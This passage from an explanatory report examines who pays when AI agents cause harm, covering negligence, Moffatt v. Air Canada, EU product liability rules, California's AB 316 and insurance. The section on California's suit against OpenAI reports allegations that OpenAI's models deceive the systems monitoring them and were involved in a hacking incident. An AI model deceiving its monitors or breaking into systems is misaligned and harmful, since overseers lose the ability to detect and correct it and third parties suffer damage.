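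Negligence is the hardest claim to make. The claimant has to show which of the companies behind the agent was careless, and each can argue that it couldn't have foreseen the agent's steps. Courts often ask only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, which weakens this defence. For example, a company that lets an agent pay refunds can foresee that some will go to the wrong person.

Missing records usually hurt the claimant, because she has the burden of proof but the companies hold the logs. She may not need to know what happened inside the model, though. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Anat Lior gives the example of an autonomous car that runs a red light. A court can infer fault from that fact alone, but an applicant who was wrongly ranked has no such obvious violation to show.

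### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and other cases

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

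The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required him to show that the airline had been careless about the accuracy of the chatbot's statement and that he had reasonably relied on it. He had a screenshot of the chat, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

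The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy in some ways. Only one company was involved, the chatbot took no action, and the claimant had the key record. If an agent misdirects a customer's refund, the customer may have no screenshot or other record of it.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled against a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and the court found neither negligence nor damage. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California accepted in 2024 that Workday, which supplies applicant-screening software, could be sued as the legal agent of the employers using it. In 2025 the court let an age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of a large group of applicants. The *Mobley* rulings didn't decide whether the software discriminated, but they mean that vendors, as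 well as their customers, can face such claims.

None of these cases concerned an agent like the retailer's. Solicitors Journal found no decision directly on point.

### The revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026. It makes a manufacturer pay for certain harm from a defective product even if it was careful, and it expressly counts software, including AI and cloud services, as a product. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) explains that a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand is the manufacturer, and that it can't use a contract to avoid liability to the victim. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) takes the view that a company that only uses software internally doesn't become a manufacturer. The retailer's vendor is therefore the more likely defendant.

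The directive gives claimants considerable help with evidence:

1. If the claimant presents enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
2. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
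3. Once there is a defect, the court presumes that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of such a defect.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. It can't disclose an action log it never kept, so the second rule may work better against a manufacturer that hides its records than against one that has none. If no log exists, a claimant would have to rely on the fourth rule.

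For most agent errors, the bigger problem is which losses the directive covers. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and destroyed or corrupted data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves, and only people, not companies, can claim. A customer could use the directive if an agent deleted her family photographs, but not if it sent her 39 euros to a stranger. ActuIA contrasts these rules with a warning from the bank JPMorgan Chase on 13 October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses.

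The new rules also apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national laws by the law firm Reed Smith. The version of the refund agent already in use stays under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether it covers software. A substantial modification can create a new product, so the date of a major update may determine which directive applies.

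Many countries are late in transposing the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts, seven that had taken first steps and five that had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Januschewsky also found that, as of 4 December, the Austrian government had still not sent parliament a bill. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, but she can ask the court to interpret existing national law in light of the directive or try to recover damages from the state.

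National laws may also differ in how much they help claimants. Finland and Sweden proposed less strict wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this, and the courts may have to decide.

### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have left each country's negligence rules in place but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Unlike product liability, the directive would have helped companies as well as individuals bring claims, and would have covered financial loss and discrimination wherever national law did.

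The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Claims outside the Product Liability Directive therefore depend on 27 sets of national rules, with no common rules to help claimants with evidence about AI. The rejected job applicant probably loses the most, because the proposal would have let her request the ranking agent's records. EU anti-discrimination law still shifts the burden of proof to the employer, but only after she finds and presents facts that suggest discrimination. The withdrawal matters less for claims about the refund agent, because the proposal's disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems.

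In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring back AI liability rules. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also called the Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. The Act may be sufficient for preventing harm, but it doesn't specify who should compensate whom when harm occurs.

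### The refund that went to a stranger

The customer with the broken kettle had paid by card, but the agent sent her 39-euro refund to a bank account named in a stranger's email. Her best claim is a contract claim against the retailer. She has to prove that she bought the kettle, that it was faulty and that she was entitled to a refund. She doesn't have to prove that the agent or anyone else was careless, because a debtor who pays the wrong person normally still owes the debt.

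The customer has the order confirmation and a card statement that shows no refund. The retailer has to show that it paid her, and a log entry marked "accepted" doesn't prove that. It would have a better defence if she had asked for the new account herself, so it matters who sent the email.

She could try to sue the vendor or the model developer, but she has no contract with either, and many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. She would gain nothing by suing them, since the retailer can pay.

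The retailer can then try to recover the money. The stranger owes it but may be impossible to find. The vendor will point out that the retailer's own rule didn't limit where refunds could go. To recover from the vendor, the retailer needs a contract term promising protection against such emails, or test results that the vendor misreported. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether a payee's name matches the account number. If the bank's records show that it reported a mismatch, and the retailer's payment system ignored it, the retailer will probably bear the loss.

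Few people would hire a lawyer over 39 euros. If the same fault affected thousands of customers, a consumer organisation might bring a representative action for them, which EU law has allowed since 2023.

### The carrier's damaged records

Suppose the vendor updates its platform one Friday evening. The refund agent misreads an error message from the parcel carrier's system and starts changing delivery addresses. By morning it has overwritten 6,000 records. The carrier spends 18,000 euros restoring the records and 25,000 euros on misdirected parcels.

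The Product Liability Directive doesn't help, because the claimant is a company and the data were professional. The carrier has these options:

- It can sue the retailer in contract if the retailer accepted terms for the data connection. Depending on those terms, it may need to prove only that the retailer's account made the changes.
- It can sue the retailer in negligence, for example because the agent had permission to change addresses when it only needed to look up parcels.
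- It can sue the vendor in negligence for releasing an update without proper tests. In some countries corrupted data may not count as damaged property, which makes this harder.
- It can sue the model developer, but it would have to show that the model was at fault and not the scaffolding, and that the developer was careless.

The carrier's access records show which account made the changes. To find out why, an expert could feed the same error message to the old and new versions of the platform. If only the new version starts changing addresses, that suggests the vendor is responsible. If both do, the expert would look again at the retailer's permissions. The expert can't run this test if the vendor has deleted the old version, so the carrier should immediately demand that the vendor keep it.

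The carrier's own conduct also matters. If it let one account change 6,000 addresses overnight without any limit, a court might hold it 20% responsible and reduce the 43,000 euros to 34,400. Suppose the retailer pays this and the vendor is responsible for the entire remaining 80%. If the vendor's contract caps its liability at a year's fees, say 24,000 euros, the retailer still loses 10,400.

### California's AB 316

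If the carrier sued in California, neither the retailer nor the vendor could defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, bars that defence for anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame another person or company. Late amendments to the bill clarified its effect on such defences and evidence (California Legislature, 2025).

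The law is narrow because the claimant still has to prove negligence or some other ground for liability. A vendor can't argue that the agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did, and both arguments may rest on exactly the same facts. The law does bar the argument that Air Canada made, but the airline lost that argument without any such statute.

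### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. In the complaint, he calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" and asks the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He also alleges that OpenAI's models deceive the systems that monitor them.

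Bonta describes the break-in as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026) and calls it "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Foreseeability matters in many claims of this kind, and defendants can still contest it under AB 316.

OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company takes misalignment seriously and has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

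The remedies that Boone describes don't include damages for Hugging Face. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on 29 September, seeking an injunction but no damages. OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit". Both cases might change how companies test agents but may settle little about how to compensate the victims.

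### Whether courts need new rules

Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer who has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law can often settle who pays for harm. He earns his living from such suits, but more neutral experts partly agree. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of British lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement on AI and English liability law. Solicitors Journal reports that this statement and a Singapore government discussion paper both found that contract and negligence law may handle many cases, with some adaptation. The customer's 39-euro claim supports this view, since ordinary contract law handles it well.

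Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The case for it is stronger when the people harmed have no contract with the company. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American courts should apply the doctrine they use for unusually dangerous activities, because no precaution fully removes the risks advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. This argument fits an experimental agent with hacking skills much better than one that processes retail refunds. Law professor Paul Ohm proposed a narrower rule to Liu and the Senate, for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

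Another law professor, Ryan Calo, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Opponents of strict liability also argue that it treats careful and careless companies alike. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, adds that the rule could restrict open-source development and might not work.

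Strict liability also wouldn't help the carrier identify whose agent had damaged its records. Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a chain in which one company's agent picks a second company's agent, which calls a third company's. No person chose that combination, and the harm may come from how the three agents interact. AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming the AI but doesn't settle how they divide the damages. Srinivasan proposes mandatory records at every handover, verifiable identities for agents, and rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

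The presumption is the most useful part, because it gives the victim someone to sue and gives that developer a reason to keep records. Srinivasan argues from legal doctrine rather than decided cases, and existing law offers victims somewhat more help than the post implies. German courts, for example, can hold several wrongdoers jointly liable when nobody can establish which of them caused the damage. But the claimant still has to identify them and show that each did something wrong, which is difficult without records. Mandatory traceability would therefore help under either standard of liability, and it would cost the retailer far less than liability without fault for every error.

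### What insurers exclude and cover

A right to compensation is worth little if the defendant can't pay. Businesses normally insure against claims, but their older policies rarely mention AI, so the insurer and the business can disagree about whether a policy covers an agent's mistake.

Some insurers are now excluding AI from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability that applies to practically any use of AI. Both exclusions are American, so a European retailer has to check its own policy for similar terms.

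Other insurers sell cover for the same risk. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025 that can pay for claims when an AI system performs worse than it did at its initial assessment. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up behind AIUC-1 arranges insurance for agents. A policy that compares performance with a baseline suits agents that get worse over time, but it may not pay for the errors of an agent that was always wrong 1% of the time.

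Insurance may still not cover these two claims. Payment fraud policies often apply only when a criminal has tricked an employee, and an AI agent isn't an employee. General liability policies may not treat overwritten delivery records as property damage. The vendor's professional liability policy might cover the faulty update, if it has no AI exclusion. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product, cyber and technology policies against the new directive. The retailer should describe the refund agent to its insurer in writing and ask whether the policy covers a payment or a data change that no employee approved.
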